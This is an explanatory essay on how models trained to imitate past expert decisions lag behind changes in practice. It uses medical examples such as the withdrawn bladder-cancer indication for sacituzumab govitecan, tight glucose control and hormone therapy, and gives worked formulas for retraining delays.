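# How models trained on past expert decisions respond when practice should change

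## Models that copy expert decisions, and practice that changes

An imitation model is trained to reproduce the decisions or advice that experts gave in recorded cases, such as those in hospital records, medical texts, court judgments or admissions files. Because these records are historical, the model reflects the practice of a particular period. Practice here means the decisions that experts usually make for a given kind of case at a given time. The right decision for the same patient can change when a trial gives disappointing results, a professional society revises its advice, or a better drug becomes available. How imitation models respond to such changes is an empirical question. Most of the measurements so far come from medicine, where dated editions of guidelines show what experts advised and when they stopped advising it.

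### A drug that left the guideline

Sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy) is an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug. In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for advanced urothelial cancer, the most common form of bladder cancer, in patients who had already received platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor (a drug that helps the immune system attack a tumour). The FDA (2021) cited early evidence from a trial with no comparison group. All 112 patients received the drug, and tumours responded in 27.7% of them. This was an accelerated approval, so the agency could make continued approval depend on a later trial confirming the benefit.

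In April 2024, the European Association of Urology's *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) then advised doctors to consider the drug as second-line treatment for patients who had received platinum chemotherapy. It gave the same advice for patients who had received a newer combination of enfortumab vedotin, another antibody-based drug, with a checkpoint inhibitor. The panel rated both recommendations weak. For the platinum group, it listed enfortumab vedotin first, with a strong rating.

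*Sacituzumab govitecan in advanced urothelial carcinoma*, by Powles, Tagawa and colleagues (2025), reported that the confirmatory trial had failed. The trial compared the drug with one of three older chemotherapies, chosen by the doctor, in 711 patients. Median survival was 10.3 months on the drug and 9.0 months on chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.087), and 7% of patients on the drug had fatal adverse events, compared with 2% on chemotherapy. The manufacturer, Gilead (2024), said on 30 May 2024, weeks after the guideline came out, that it would discuss the results with the FDA. Later that year it decided to withdraw the bladder-cancer indication, which The ASCO Post reported did not affect the drug's other approved uses. The FDA announced the final withdrawal on 22 November. The panel's next edition, *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer*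 by van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues (2025), came out in March 2025 without either recommendation.

Suppose a doctor today used a model trained on data ending in April 2024 for a patient whose cancer had progressed after platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor. If the training data were prescriptions, the model would rank sacituzumab govitecan by how often oncologists had chosen it for such patients up to that date. If the data were texts, the answer would probably present the drug as an option to consider, supported by a response rate of about 27% and the accelerated approval, all of which was accurate in April 2024.

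Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, use the same drug to illustrate what they call an overconfident rationale. This is a persuasive case for a treatment that cites the old response rate and the old recommendation but omits the withdrawal and the failed trial. The example is hypothetical, and they did not record a model making this error. The patient in the example risks severe diarrhoea or a dangerous loss of white blood cells, with no confirmed gain in survival, and loses time that could have been spent on a better option.

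Later training data would help, though perhaps less than the dates suggest. Texts collected up to December 2024 would include three years of mostly favourable writing about the drug in bladder cancer and about seven months of bad news. To explain a pattern in their results, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that language models encode established guidelines more strongly because other authors cite them so widely, while newer knowledge appears less often in the training text. Even current text can be mixed. In the EAU's 2026 edition, the passage on sacituzumab govitecan still opens with the words "new and promising" and mentions the trial and the withdrawal only some lines later, while the table of recommendations omits the drug.

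### What the model learns to match

In the common form of imitation model, each training example pairs a description of a case, *x*, with the decision that the expert took, *a*. For a cancer patient *x* might contain the diagnosis, the stage, earlier treatments and blood results, and *a* the drug that the oncologist prescribed. The model assigns a probability to every available decision, and training adjusts its parameters θ to make this sum over the recorded cases as small as possible:

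$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

The penalty for a case is small when the model gave a high probability to what the expert did. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the experts' frequencies. If oncologists gave sacituzumab govitecan to 15 of every 100 patients of some type, the model scores best by giving the drug a probability of 15% for that type. In use, the model takes a new *x* and returns these probabilities, a ranked list of decisions, or only the most likely decision.

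The formula includes neither the oncologist's reason for choosing the drug nor the patient's outcome, so a failed trial does not directly change the target. If the hospitals that ran the confirmatory trial had contributed their records to the training data, the failed trial could even have made the model more likely to choose the drug, because each of the 349 patients who received at least one dose would have counted as another example of a doctor giving it.

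A hand-written rule is easier to correct than an imitation model. A programmer could have encoded the 2024 advice in one line: if the cancer has progressed after platinum chemotherapy, list sacituzumab govitecan as an option. Like the model, the rule would give outdated advice until someone changed it, but in 2025 an editor could find the line and delete it. An imitation model has no such line because its tendency to suggest the drug is spread over many parameters that training fitted to all the cases together. Some of those parameters may also support suggesting the drug for breast cancer, where it remains in use.

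Other models are trained on outcomes, meaning what happened to the patient or case after the decision, such as recovery or death. A developer can train a model to predict the outcome under each treatment, or to choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Poor survival would then count against a drug however often doctors prescribed it. The model's recommendation can depend on which outcome the developer picks. In the confirmatory trial, tumours responded in 23% of patients on sacituzumab govitecan and 14% on chemotherapy, so a model that maximised tumour response would have kept recommending the drug. A model trained on survival would have predicted little difference between the two treatments.

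### Who or what is imitated

Order recommenders, which suggest tests and treatments based on what clinicians ordered for similar patients, fit the description above most closely. They are trained to predict the next set of orders from the patient's record so far, and they output a ranked list. The age of the past orders affects how useful those orders are as training data.

Models of admissions panels and courts work in much the same way. They take an applicant's file or the facts of a case as input and are trained to predict the admission decision or the ruling. In courts, earlier judgments are often a source of law, so a model that copies them is copying something judges also have reason to follow, at least until a legislature or a higher court changes the rule.

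Language models imitate doctors' decisions less directly. During the main stage of training, a developer adjusts the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns to reproduce what people wrote about medicine, a mix of guidelines, trial reports, textbooks and forum posts, and only occasionally a doctor's decision about a particular patient. Training on text has an advantage over training on prescriptions because texts contain reasons, and sometimes the news that advice has changed, so the same model may be able to produce both the old answer and the new one.

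Later stages of training make "imitation model" an even looser description of a language model. Developers often train the model to imitate example answers that people wrote, then reward answers that graders prefer or that a program can verify, which is not imitation. A doctor can also supply the current guideline with the question, but Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, found that answers often took up only part of a revision even when the model was given the updated evidence. The name fits a language model to the extent that its answers follow what experts wrote in the past, which varies with the training and the question.

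### Where revisions come from

A revision is a change in the right decision for the same case, because of new evidence, a new rule or new conditions. A doctor who changes treatment because a patient's scan has worsened is not making a revision, because the worse scan makes it a different case. An imitation model can copy that response from old records.

Guidelines also change in ways other than withdrawing advice. Zeng and colleagues compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and catalogued 1,709 revisions to individual recommendations, of which 541 were additions and only 75 were removals. Others changed a dose, a threshold, the strength of the advice or the patients to whom it applied. When a guideline adds a treatment, a model trained on past prescriptions has few or no examples of it to copy. In the same 2025 edition that dropped sacituzumab govitecan, the panel added a recommendation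 for another drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, in tumours with high levels of the protein HER2 (EAU, *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer*, 2025).

New evidence can overturn a decision even when the patients and the drug have not changed. Sacituzumab govitecan was as effective after May 2024 as before, but doctors had learned more about its effects, and in hindsight the earlier prescriptions rested on too little evidence. The new evidence still left room for judgement. The confidence interval for the trial's hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups, was 0.73 to 1.02, so a real survival benefit remained possible, and Powles and colleagues thought that early toxicity might have affected the result. "The right decision" after a revision usually means the best reading of the evidence by the people responsible for the advice.

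A revised guideline or rule is a separate event, with its own date and sometimes its own reason. About nine months after Gilead's statement, the EAU panel removed its advice. In 2025 it cited the withdrawal of the US approval as the reason, and it described the trial in the 2026 edition. Classification rules can also change what doctors do. Huang and colleagues describe a patient with a 3.5 cm lung tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest. Under the staging manual in force through 2024, this was stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. Since January 2025 it has been stage IIIB, which points towards chemotherapy and radiation without surgery.

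Conditions can also change, so a decision that would be wrong now may have been correct when it was made. For example, if bacteria in a region become resistant to the antibiotic that doctors there have always given first, the records of its past success are still accurate, but they are no longer a guide to treatment.

### Three names for the mismatch

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers describe these situations as dataset shift, the general term for any difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. Dataset shift occurs, for example, when a model trained at a specialist cancer centre is used at a district hospital where the patients are frailer and some of the drugs are unavailable.

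Covariate shift is dataset shift in which the mix of cases changes but the right decision for each case does not. Bladder cancer treatment is an example. Of the 711 patients in the confirmatory trial, who enrolled in 2021 and 2022, only 39 had previously taken enfortumab vedotin. The EAU panel now expects most patients to be candidates for that drug plus a checkpoint inhibitor as their first treatment, so many more will already have had it when they need second-line treatment. For those patients the panel advised platinum combination chemotherapy in 2024 and still does in 2026. A model trained on records from 2021 and 2022 would have few examples of such patients, but those examples would not teach it the wrong treatment.

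In concept shift, the right decision for the same case changes. If *a*\* is the right decision, concept shift changes P(*a*\* | *x*), while covariate shift changes only P(*x*). For example, sacituzumab govitecan was an option in April 2024 but not in March 2025 for the patient who had had platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the related term "concept drift" to updated clinical recommendations in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*.

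Under covariate shift, the old records stay useful, and a developer can collect more of the cases that have become common or give the existing ones more weight. Under concept shift, some of the old records now contain the wrong answer, and adding more like them reinforces the error. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the records don't show which drugs a patient has already taken, for example, a change in the mix of patients will look like a change in how doctors treat the same patient.

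Recorded decisions can also differ from the right ones. After a revision, some doctors continue their old practice for months or years, and their decisions go into the record. During this period, a hospital that checks an imitation model against last month's prescriptions may find excellent agreement because both the model and the doctors are out of date.

Doctors can change course when a treatment's results disappoint. An oncologist who prescribed sacituzumab govitecan in 2023 hoped it would extend the patient's life, and could stop prescribing it after seeing several patients do badly or after reading the trial. An imitation model's training target includes the prescription but not the goal behind it. The model's output can change if developers retrain it on records from after doctors changed their practice, if a user supplies the new guideline, or if someone adds outcomes to the target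 or intervenes by hand.

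## How experts revise their practice, and how long it takes

Doctors are trained to learn from their own results, as when an oncologist gives up on a drug after several patients do badly. In *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) note that US physicians must complete a residency, typically as long as medical school, in which they see what treatments do to patients. They also note that evidence-based medicine arose in the 1990s because too many decisions rested on the opinions of individual experts.

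Colleagues and employers also shape what a doctor does. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) sorts 946 influences from 84 publications into six groups, two of which are colleagues and the institution. Some institutions audit their doctors by comparing recorded decisions with a standard and reporting the result back. *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000) describes an experiment at five dialysis centres in which doctors received data on their own practice and the relevant published evidence. In the feedback group, 15.3% of patients received peritoneal dialysis, the less used method, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

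Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, carry more authority. In a US survey that Balas and Boren cite, family doctors and internists rated these trials the most valuable kind of evidence for changing practice. Guideline panels turn trial results into advice, sometimes years later.

A regulator can also withdraw a product's approval. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 on early evidence, then revoked that approval in November 2011 after later trials showed no gain in survival. Regulators can't change much of medicine this way, because they don't license surgical techniques or blood sugar targets.

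### Why personal experience is a weak teacher

National stroke guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial in about 2,500 patients then found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. A doctor who fitted the stockings to 50 patients would have seen about 45 stay free of clots, but she could not have known that about 45 would have stayed free without them.

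Her difficulty has a standard formal description. Let *Y*(1) be a patient's outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) the outcome without it. The effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but the doctor only ever sees one of the two. What she can do is compare the patients she treated (*A* = 1) with those she did not (*A* = 0), and the difference between their average outcomes splits into two parts:

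$$E[Y(1)\mid A{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid A{=}0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid A{=}1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid A{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid A{=}0]\big)$$

She wants the average effect on the patients she treated. The bracketed part is how much the two groups would have differed without treatment. A useful drug can look harmful if she gives it only to her sickest patients, and a useless one can look good if she gives it only to those fit enough to tolerate it. Randomisation removes the bracketed part on average, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

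Small numbers also make it harder for a doctor to learn from experience. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with the stockings and 1% of those without them. Among her 50 patients, the doctor would have seen two or three cases, which she could easily have blamed on frail skin or bad luck. Many patients also start treatment when they feel worst and would have improved regardless. Doctors learn best from experience when an effect is large and quick. They can see without a trial that insulin lowers blood sugar, but not whether lowering it saves lives.

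### How often established practice fails a trial

The stockings are among the 396 medical reversals that Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) listed in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They define a reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They read *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. They excluded 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning those used only within research, and then 1,229 of the remaining 1,644 because the results were positive or inconclusive. Finally, they dropped 19 of the 415 remaining tentative reversals because systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question, contradicted them.

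The 396 trials make up 13% of all the trials and about 24% of those that tested an established practice. Neither figure measures how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and editors of leading journals like surprising results. The paper also counts trials rather than separate practices, and two of its 20 examples test the same operation, coronary bypass on a beating heart. It also treats a practice as "established" even if only some doctors used it.

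Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. Some entries are debatable. Nicotine patches in pregnancy are on the list because one trial found no benefit. A later review found that nicotine replacement raised the rate of quitting by about 40%, but this result disappeared when the reviewers left out potentially biased trials. The reversal rate is lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covered leading oncology journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials. Those 64 were about 13% of the trials that tested established practices.

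Even if the count of 396 is heavily discounted, imitation models can still learn many practices that later failed a trial. Only a third of the 396 are medicines. Most of the rest, such as operations and screening tests, stop appearing in a hospital's records only when its doctors stop ordering them.

### Where the 17 years come from

The usual estimate is that practice takes 17 years to catch up with evidence. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) traced the figure to an article by Balas and Boren, which had 2,237 citations by April 2025. Of 135 recent papers citing the Balas and Boren article, 77 cited it for the 17-year figure. In October 2026, *Bridging the research–practice gap in infant neuromotor development* still described the average 17-year delay as well documented.

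Balas and Boren estimated how long a procedure takes to reach 50% use after a landmark trial. For each of nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack, they divided the current rate of use by the years since the trial. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. Starting from zero, it would reach 50% after 50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years. They attributed 6.3 of those years to the time evidence takes to reach reviews and textbooks, and the other 9.3 to the time from there to the clinic.

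Adoption times vary widely around the average. Cholesterol screening reached 65% use by 1995, 11 years after its landmark trial, and at that pace would have reached half of patients in under nine years. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20% use by 1989, 18 years after their trial, and at that pace would have taken 45 years to reach half. The method also assumes that use grows at a constant rate and that the landmark trial should have settled the question as soon as it was published.

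The 17-year figure has a different origin. Balas and Boren reached it by adding up separate studies of separate stages, according to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of 23 papers on delays in medical research. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Few of the 23 papers measured the same thing, and only one followed evidence through to use. Two other estimates of 17 years covered different parts of the process, and Morris and colleagues suspected that the estimates agree partly because longer delays are hard to trace.

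Newer estimates are not much shorter. *So what?* (2025), a review of the impact of implementation research, cites a study in which five cancer-control practices took an average of 15 years to get from publication to implementation, ranging from 13 years for advising patients to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography. Urgency can shorten the process considerably, and *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why Covid vaccines might take only 17 months. Thomson and colleagues add that nobody has established the right pace, and that some doctors moved too fast in the pandemic by adopting ivermectin before there was adequate evidence.

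All of these figures describe adoption. Abandonment is a separate process, and researchers have measured it less often.

### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, which doctors once thought might be a protective response to stress. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, reported fewer deaths among surgical intensive-care patients when staff used insulin to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical-care organisations then pushed hard for early adoption in both surgical and medical units, even though the Leuven team could not reproduce the result in its own medical unit. In March 2009 the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, with 6,104 patients, found more deaths under tight glucose control.

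Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 US intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They classified each patient by the most extreme glucose reading on the first day. The table shows changes relative to the existing share.

| First-day glucose | Share before the Leuven trial | Change per quarter after Leuven | Change after NICE-SUGAR |
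|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control (80–110 mg/dL) | 17.2% | +1.7% | none |
| Too low (under 70 mg/dL) | 3.0% | +2.5% | immediate fall of 22.4%, then flat |
| High (180 mg/dL or more) | 40.2% | −0.6% | none |

Growing at 1.7% every three months, the share of admissions under tight glucose control would have passed 25% by early 2009. It stayed at that level for almost four years after a trial linked the practice to extra deaths. The only change was that dangerously low glucose levels became rarer. These lows had grown more common until the trial came out, even though staff could see them on the glucose meter all along. Perhaps doctors kept the same target range but took more care near its lower end.

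First-day glucose is an imperfect sign of what a unit intends. The 17.2% before Leuven must include many patients whose glucose was normal without treatment, and some units may have relaxed their targets in ways that a first-day reading doesn't show. Asking doctors what they practise is no more reliable. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) cites a German study in which 65% of units believed they practised tight control in patients with sepsis, but only 6% of the patients were in the tight range.

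Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024) pooled data on about 14,000 patients and found almost equal death rates, 27.3% under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control. Severe low blood sugar was still more than three times as likely under tight control. The units that continued tight control were therefore probably doing less harm than NICE-SUGAR suggested, though they had no benefit to offset the risk.

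### Hormone therapy after 2002

Practice can also change within months. In the 1990s more than one in four US women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestin, partly in the belief that it protected the heart. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial, reported that taking the two hormones together raised the risk of heart disease, stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) found that between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, fell by 66%, and those for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by 33%.

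Evidence of harm alone had not been enough to cause a rapid drop in hormone therapy use. After a 1998 trial failed to show that it protected women with heart disease, use among women having mammograms in San Francisco fell by only about 1% a quarter. After the results of a later trial came out in July 2002, it fell by 18% a quarter. The later trial had enrolled healthy women, so its results applied to far more of those taking the pills, and they were widely reported in the news. Women who read the news could also stop taking the pills without waiting for their doctors, whereas a patient in intensive care cannot stop an insulin drip.

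Hormone use kept falling for a long time. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimated that it fell from 26.9% of postmenopausal women in the US in 1999 to 4.7% by early 2020. The decline probably went too far. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), prescriptions also fell sharply among younger menopausal women, many of whom take hormones for symptoms such as hot flushes, not to prevent heart disease. In November 2025 the FDA began removing the boxed warnings added after the trial. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* agreed that too few women were getting treatment, but doubted some of the wider health benefits officials claimed.

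Prescribing had started to recover before the regulator acted. In a Johns Hopkins analysis of 103,488 patients, reported in *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends* (Sarnak, 2026), the rate was no higher than 28 prescriptions per 1,000 patients through 2024 but reached 61 in the first quarter of 2026. The analysis attributes the increase partly to patient demand and media coverage. A model trained on US prescriptions from 2015 would have learned the overcorrection, just as one trained on prescriptions from 1999 would have learned the original mistake.

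### Do experts freeze too?

Defenders of imitation models can fairly object that doctors also learn most of their practice in one period and then keep working that way. The best-known evidence is a systematic review by Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), which found that doctors who had been in practice longer tended to give lower-quality care.

Most such studies compare older and younger doctors at a single point in time, so they cannot distinguish a doctor whose practice has declined from one who was trained to an earlier standard and kept to it. Many also measure quality as adherence to current guidelines, which penalises failure to update more than poor judgement at the bedside. This emphasis hardly weakens the objection here, because failure to update is what the models are criticised for.

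A profession's practice can change through turnover even if none of its members change their minds. If doctors' careers lasted 35 years, about 3% would leave each year, and newcomers trained to the current standard would make up half the profession after 17.5 years. (This matches the famous figure only because of the assumed career length.) Turnover gives the profession an advantage over a model that nobody retrains, but it is slow. It cannot explain the 66% fall in prescriptions within a year, which happened because doctors and patients changed their minds.

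Variation between clinicians seems to me the stronger reply in substance, and the glucose story supports it well.

The NICE-SUGAR investigators, explaining why a trial was needed, noted that many professional bodies recommended tight control but some clinicians rarely used it. Kaukonen and colleagues examined 49 units in Australia and New Zealand and found that none had practised it before or after the trial. Average first-day glucose barely changed, from 7.96 to 8.03 mmol/L (about 143 to 145 mg/dL). These units had no tight-control practice to abandon, and their ordinary care closely matched that of the trial's control group.

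Dissenters matter for the same reason. A doctor who doubts the standard treatment and tries something else produces cases that would not otherwise exist, and sometimes she goes on to organise the trial. Dissenters can be wrong, as they were about ivermectin for COVID-19. Dissent also does not always appear when it is needed. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors gave lidocaine preventively after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

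### The standard for a model

A fair test compares a model with what doctors were doing on the same date for the same kind of patient, and separately with the best advice then available. The gap between model and doctors can vary sharply from case to case. A model trained on US intensive-care records from early 2009 and still used in 2012 would have recommended tight control about as often as doctors did at the time. A model trained on prescriptions up to June 2002 and used a year later would have suggested Prempro roughly three times as often as doctors were then prescribing it.

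At Balas and Boren's average pace, only 16% of eligible patients would be receiving an effective new treatment five years after its landmark trial. A model that recommended the treatment to 30% of eligible patients at that point would be far behind the evidence, but it would still be ahead of doctors' usual practice.

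## Why a model fitted to past decisions repeats them

How far a model falls behind doctors after a revision depends on which records its developer used and how often it is retrained. In a simple case, the delay can be calculated from the training formula.

### An average over periods

Take one type of case, *x*, in records that span several periods. In period *t* the records hold $n_t(x)$ such cases, and experts chose action *a* in a share $p_t(a\mid x)$ of them. If the date is not among the model's inputs, the model has to give a single probability $q(a\mid x)$ for all periods at once. Its total penalty on these cases, known as the log-loss, is

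$$L_x(q) = -\sum_t n_t(x)\sum_a p_t(a\mid x)\,\log q(a\mid x)$$

Since *q* is the same in every period, one can add up the periods first. Let $n(x)$ be the total number of such cases and $w_t(x)=n_t(x)/n(x)$ the share that comes from period *t*. The experts' average over the whole record is then

$$\bar p(a\mid x)=\sum_t w_t(x)\,p_t(a\mid x)$$

and the penalty becomes

$$L_x(q)=n(x)\left[-\sum_a \bar p(a\mid x)\log \bar p(a\mid x)+\sum_a \bar p(a\mid x)\log\frac{\bar p(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}\right]$$

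The first sum does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when *q* equals the experts' average and positive otherwise, so training pushes a sufficiently flexible model towards that average.

Suppose a hospital has records of 600 cases from an earlier period, when doctors chose treatment A 90% of the time, and 200 from a later period, when they chose it 10% of the time. A model fitted to all 800 cases together estimates the probability of A as 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, which matches neither period. It therefore still recommends A, even though doctors in the later period chose it in only 10% of cases.

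The mix of old and new records varies by condition, so the same model can be current on one condition and years behind on another. Records are often mostly new for a condition that the hospital has only recently begun to see. If the hospital now rarely sees a condition, the average of its recorded decisions stays close to the old practice for a long time.

The formula leaves out outcomes, so a prescription that harmed the patient counts as much as one that cured the patient. Outcomes can still influence the model through later decisions, because doctors renew prescriptions that are working and stop those that aren't. But the model then copies the doctors' reactions without any measure of the benefit.

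### How long until the recommendation changes

Suppose every expert chose A until month 0 and has chosen B since, and the hospital retrains its model every month and shows doctors only the most probable action. If it trains on the last 36 months with equal weight, then after *m* months the data contain *m* months of B and 36 − *m* of A, so the model shows B only once *m* passes 18.

A developer can also give older records less weight. With a data half-life of *h* months, a record *s* months old has weight $2^{-s/h}$, and records from the last *m* months carry a share $1-2^{-m/h}$ of the total weight. That share reaches one half when *m* = *h*. The measured half-life for hospital orders is about four months, so the recommendation would change after about that long.

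Experts seldom all move together. If only a share *r* of them switch to B and the rest stay with A, B overtakes A when

$$m=\frac{18}{r}\quad\text{(36-month window)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad m=h\,\log_2\frac{2r}{2r-1}\quad\text{(half-life }h\text{)}$$

| Training records | All experts switch | 80% switch | 60% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 36 months, equal weight | 18 months | 22.5 months | 30 months |
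| Half-life of *h* months | *h* months | about 1.4*h* | about 2.6*h* |
| Everything since ten years before the switch | 10 years | 16.7 years | 50 years |
| Never retrained | never | never | never |

When practice has changed, retraining a model on every past record is nearly as bad as not retraining it at all, even though more data usually make a model more accurate. If 60% of experts have switched to the new practice, a model trained on the full archive keeps recommending the old one for half a century.

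These times assume a constant number of cases per month and a record of A long enough to fill the window. If the monthly number of cases doubled at month 0, the 36-month model would change after 12 months instead of 18. The times also assume that doctors decide independently of the model. Doctors who follow the model add more examples of A to its next training set, which lengthens the delay.

Showing the probabilities would help, because a doctor who saw B rise from 0% to 40% over 14 months would have a clue that practice was changing. The top recommendation stays at A for all of those months and then switches to B.

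Most new treatments spread gradually. If use of B rises in a straight line, the model's probability for B equals doctors' rate of choosing B at the average date of its training data. That date is 18 months ago for the 36-month window and about 1.44*h* months ago for exponential fading. At the 3.2 percentage points a year that Balas and Boren estimated, the 36-month model would be 4.8 points behind doctors. The model's own lag matters most when doctors change their practice quickly, as they did with hormone therapy in 2002. Monthly retraining would not have changed a model's advice on tight glucose control after the NICE-SUGAR trial, because US intensive care units carried on as before.

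### Which changes the model can follow

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of cases changes, every $p_t(a\mid x)$ is the same, and their weighted average equals that shared distribution because the weights add up to one. A hospital whose patients grow older and sicker can keep using its model, provided the old records include enough patients like the new ones. For patients unlike any in the records, the formula does not determine the model's prediction, which depends on how the particular model extrapolates.

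Concept shift changes the $p_t(a\mid x)$ themselves, and the model mixes the old answers with the new.

When a donor liver becomes available in the United States, someone has to match it to a patient on the waiting list. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) used national records from 1995 to 2020 to estimate how much weight these decisions gave to each of eight features, such as age and blood test results. In 2000, creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and INR (a measure of slow clotting) had the least weight. Their weight rose after 2002, when a severity score called MELD, which relies heavily on both, came into use. It fell towards the end of the decade as more patients received priority for conditions that MELD does not reflect, and rose again after 2015, when a cap on these exceptions took effect.

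The method had no information about these rules, so the match with the known dates is good evidence that the shifts were real. An ordinary imitation model trained on all 25 years would give INR an average weight that describes no particular year. The importance of bilirubin, the third blood test in the score, is harder to interpret. It did not rise until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues suggest this may be because patients had become much sicker by then. A change in the patients can therefore look like a change in practice, even in an analysis designed to find changes in practice.

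### What adding the date achieves

The obvious fix is to give the model the date of each case. Its target is then $p_t(a\mid x)$ for each period rather than an average across periods. Once the records include enough cases from after the change, the model can predict the latest month's practice when given that month as the date.

Dividing the record into periods makes it harder to get enough cases for each one. Hüyük and colleagues measured the effect with simulated decision-makers matching real organs and patients. One of them changed its priorities abruptly at a set moment, as doctors might after a new guideline. Fitting a single set of priorities to its whole record gave an average error of 0.262. Splitting the record into five equal parts raised the error to 0.333, and splitting it into ten raised it to 0.398. A method that let priorities change gradually while sharing information between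 neighbouring dates reduced the error to 0.150. A developer who adds the date therefore also needs some assumption about how fast practice changes.

Many records contain indirect evidence of their date. A MELD score in a patient's file places the case in 2002 or later, and a prescription for a new drug places it after the drug's introduction. A flexible model can use such evidence to separate old practice from new even if the developer removed the date.

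Including the date as an input does not help a model predict a change in practice that came after its last training record. For a future month, the model either repeats the latest practice or continues the trend, depending on its design. A model trained on San Francisco's hormone use up to June 2002 could have extended the slow decline of about 1% a quarter, but it could not have predicted the drop of 18% a quarter that followed the trial result in July, because nothing in the earlier prescriptions indicated that result.

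### What a formula gains by copying an expert

Psychologists were building models that imitate experts long before machine learning became common, because experts can be inconsistent. A clinician shown the same file twice may give two different answers because she is tired or distracted, or has just seen an unusual patient. A formula fitted to her judgments gives the same answer every time.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted to a person's judgments could be more accurate than that person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both sets of ratings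 against the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of the pairs. The gain was small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When he fitted each formula on a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The arithmetic behind the result shows what the gain depends on. Let $R_e$ be the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, *G* the agreement between that formula and the one fitted to the judge, $R_s$ the consistency with which the judge follows her own formula, and *C* any skill she has beyond it. Her accuracy and the formula's are

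$$r_{\text{judge}}=G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{formula}}=G R_e$$

For the average psychologist, *G* was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46 and $R_s$ was 0.77. The formula scored 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the psychologist, inconsistency reduced this to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and her extra skill added back only about 0.04.

The advantage also appears in other fields. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled studies of this kind and found that models of judges outperformed the judges, by a larger margin where an objective standard defined the right answer. Bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies seemed to be an exception, classifying 74% of firms correctly while their models classified 72% correctly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that when Goldberg reanalysed the data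 in 1976 after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, most of the models outperformed the loan officers.

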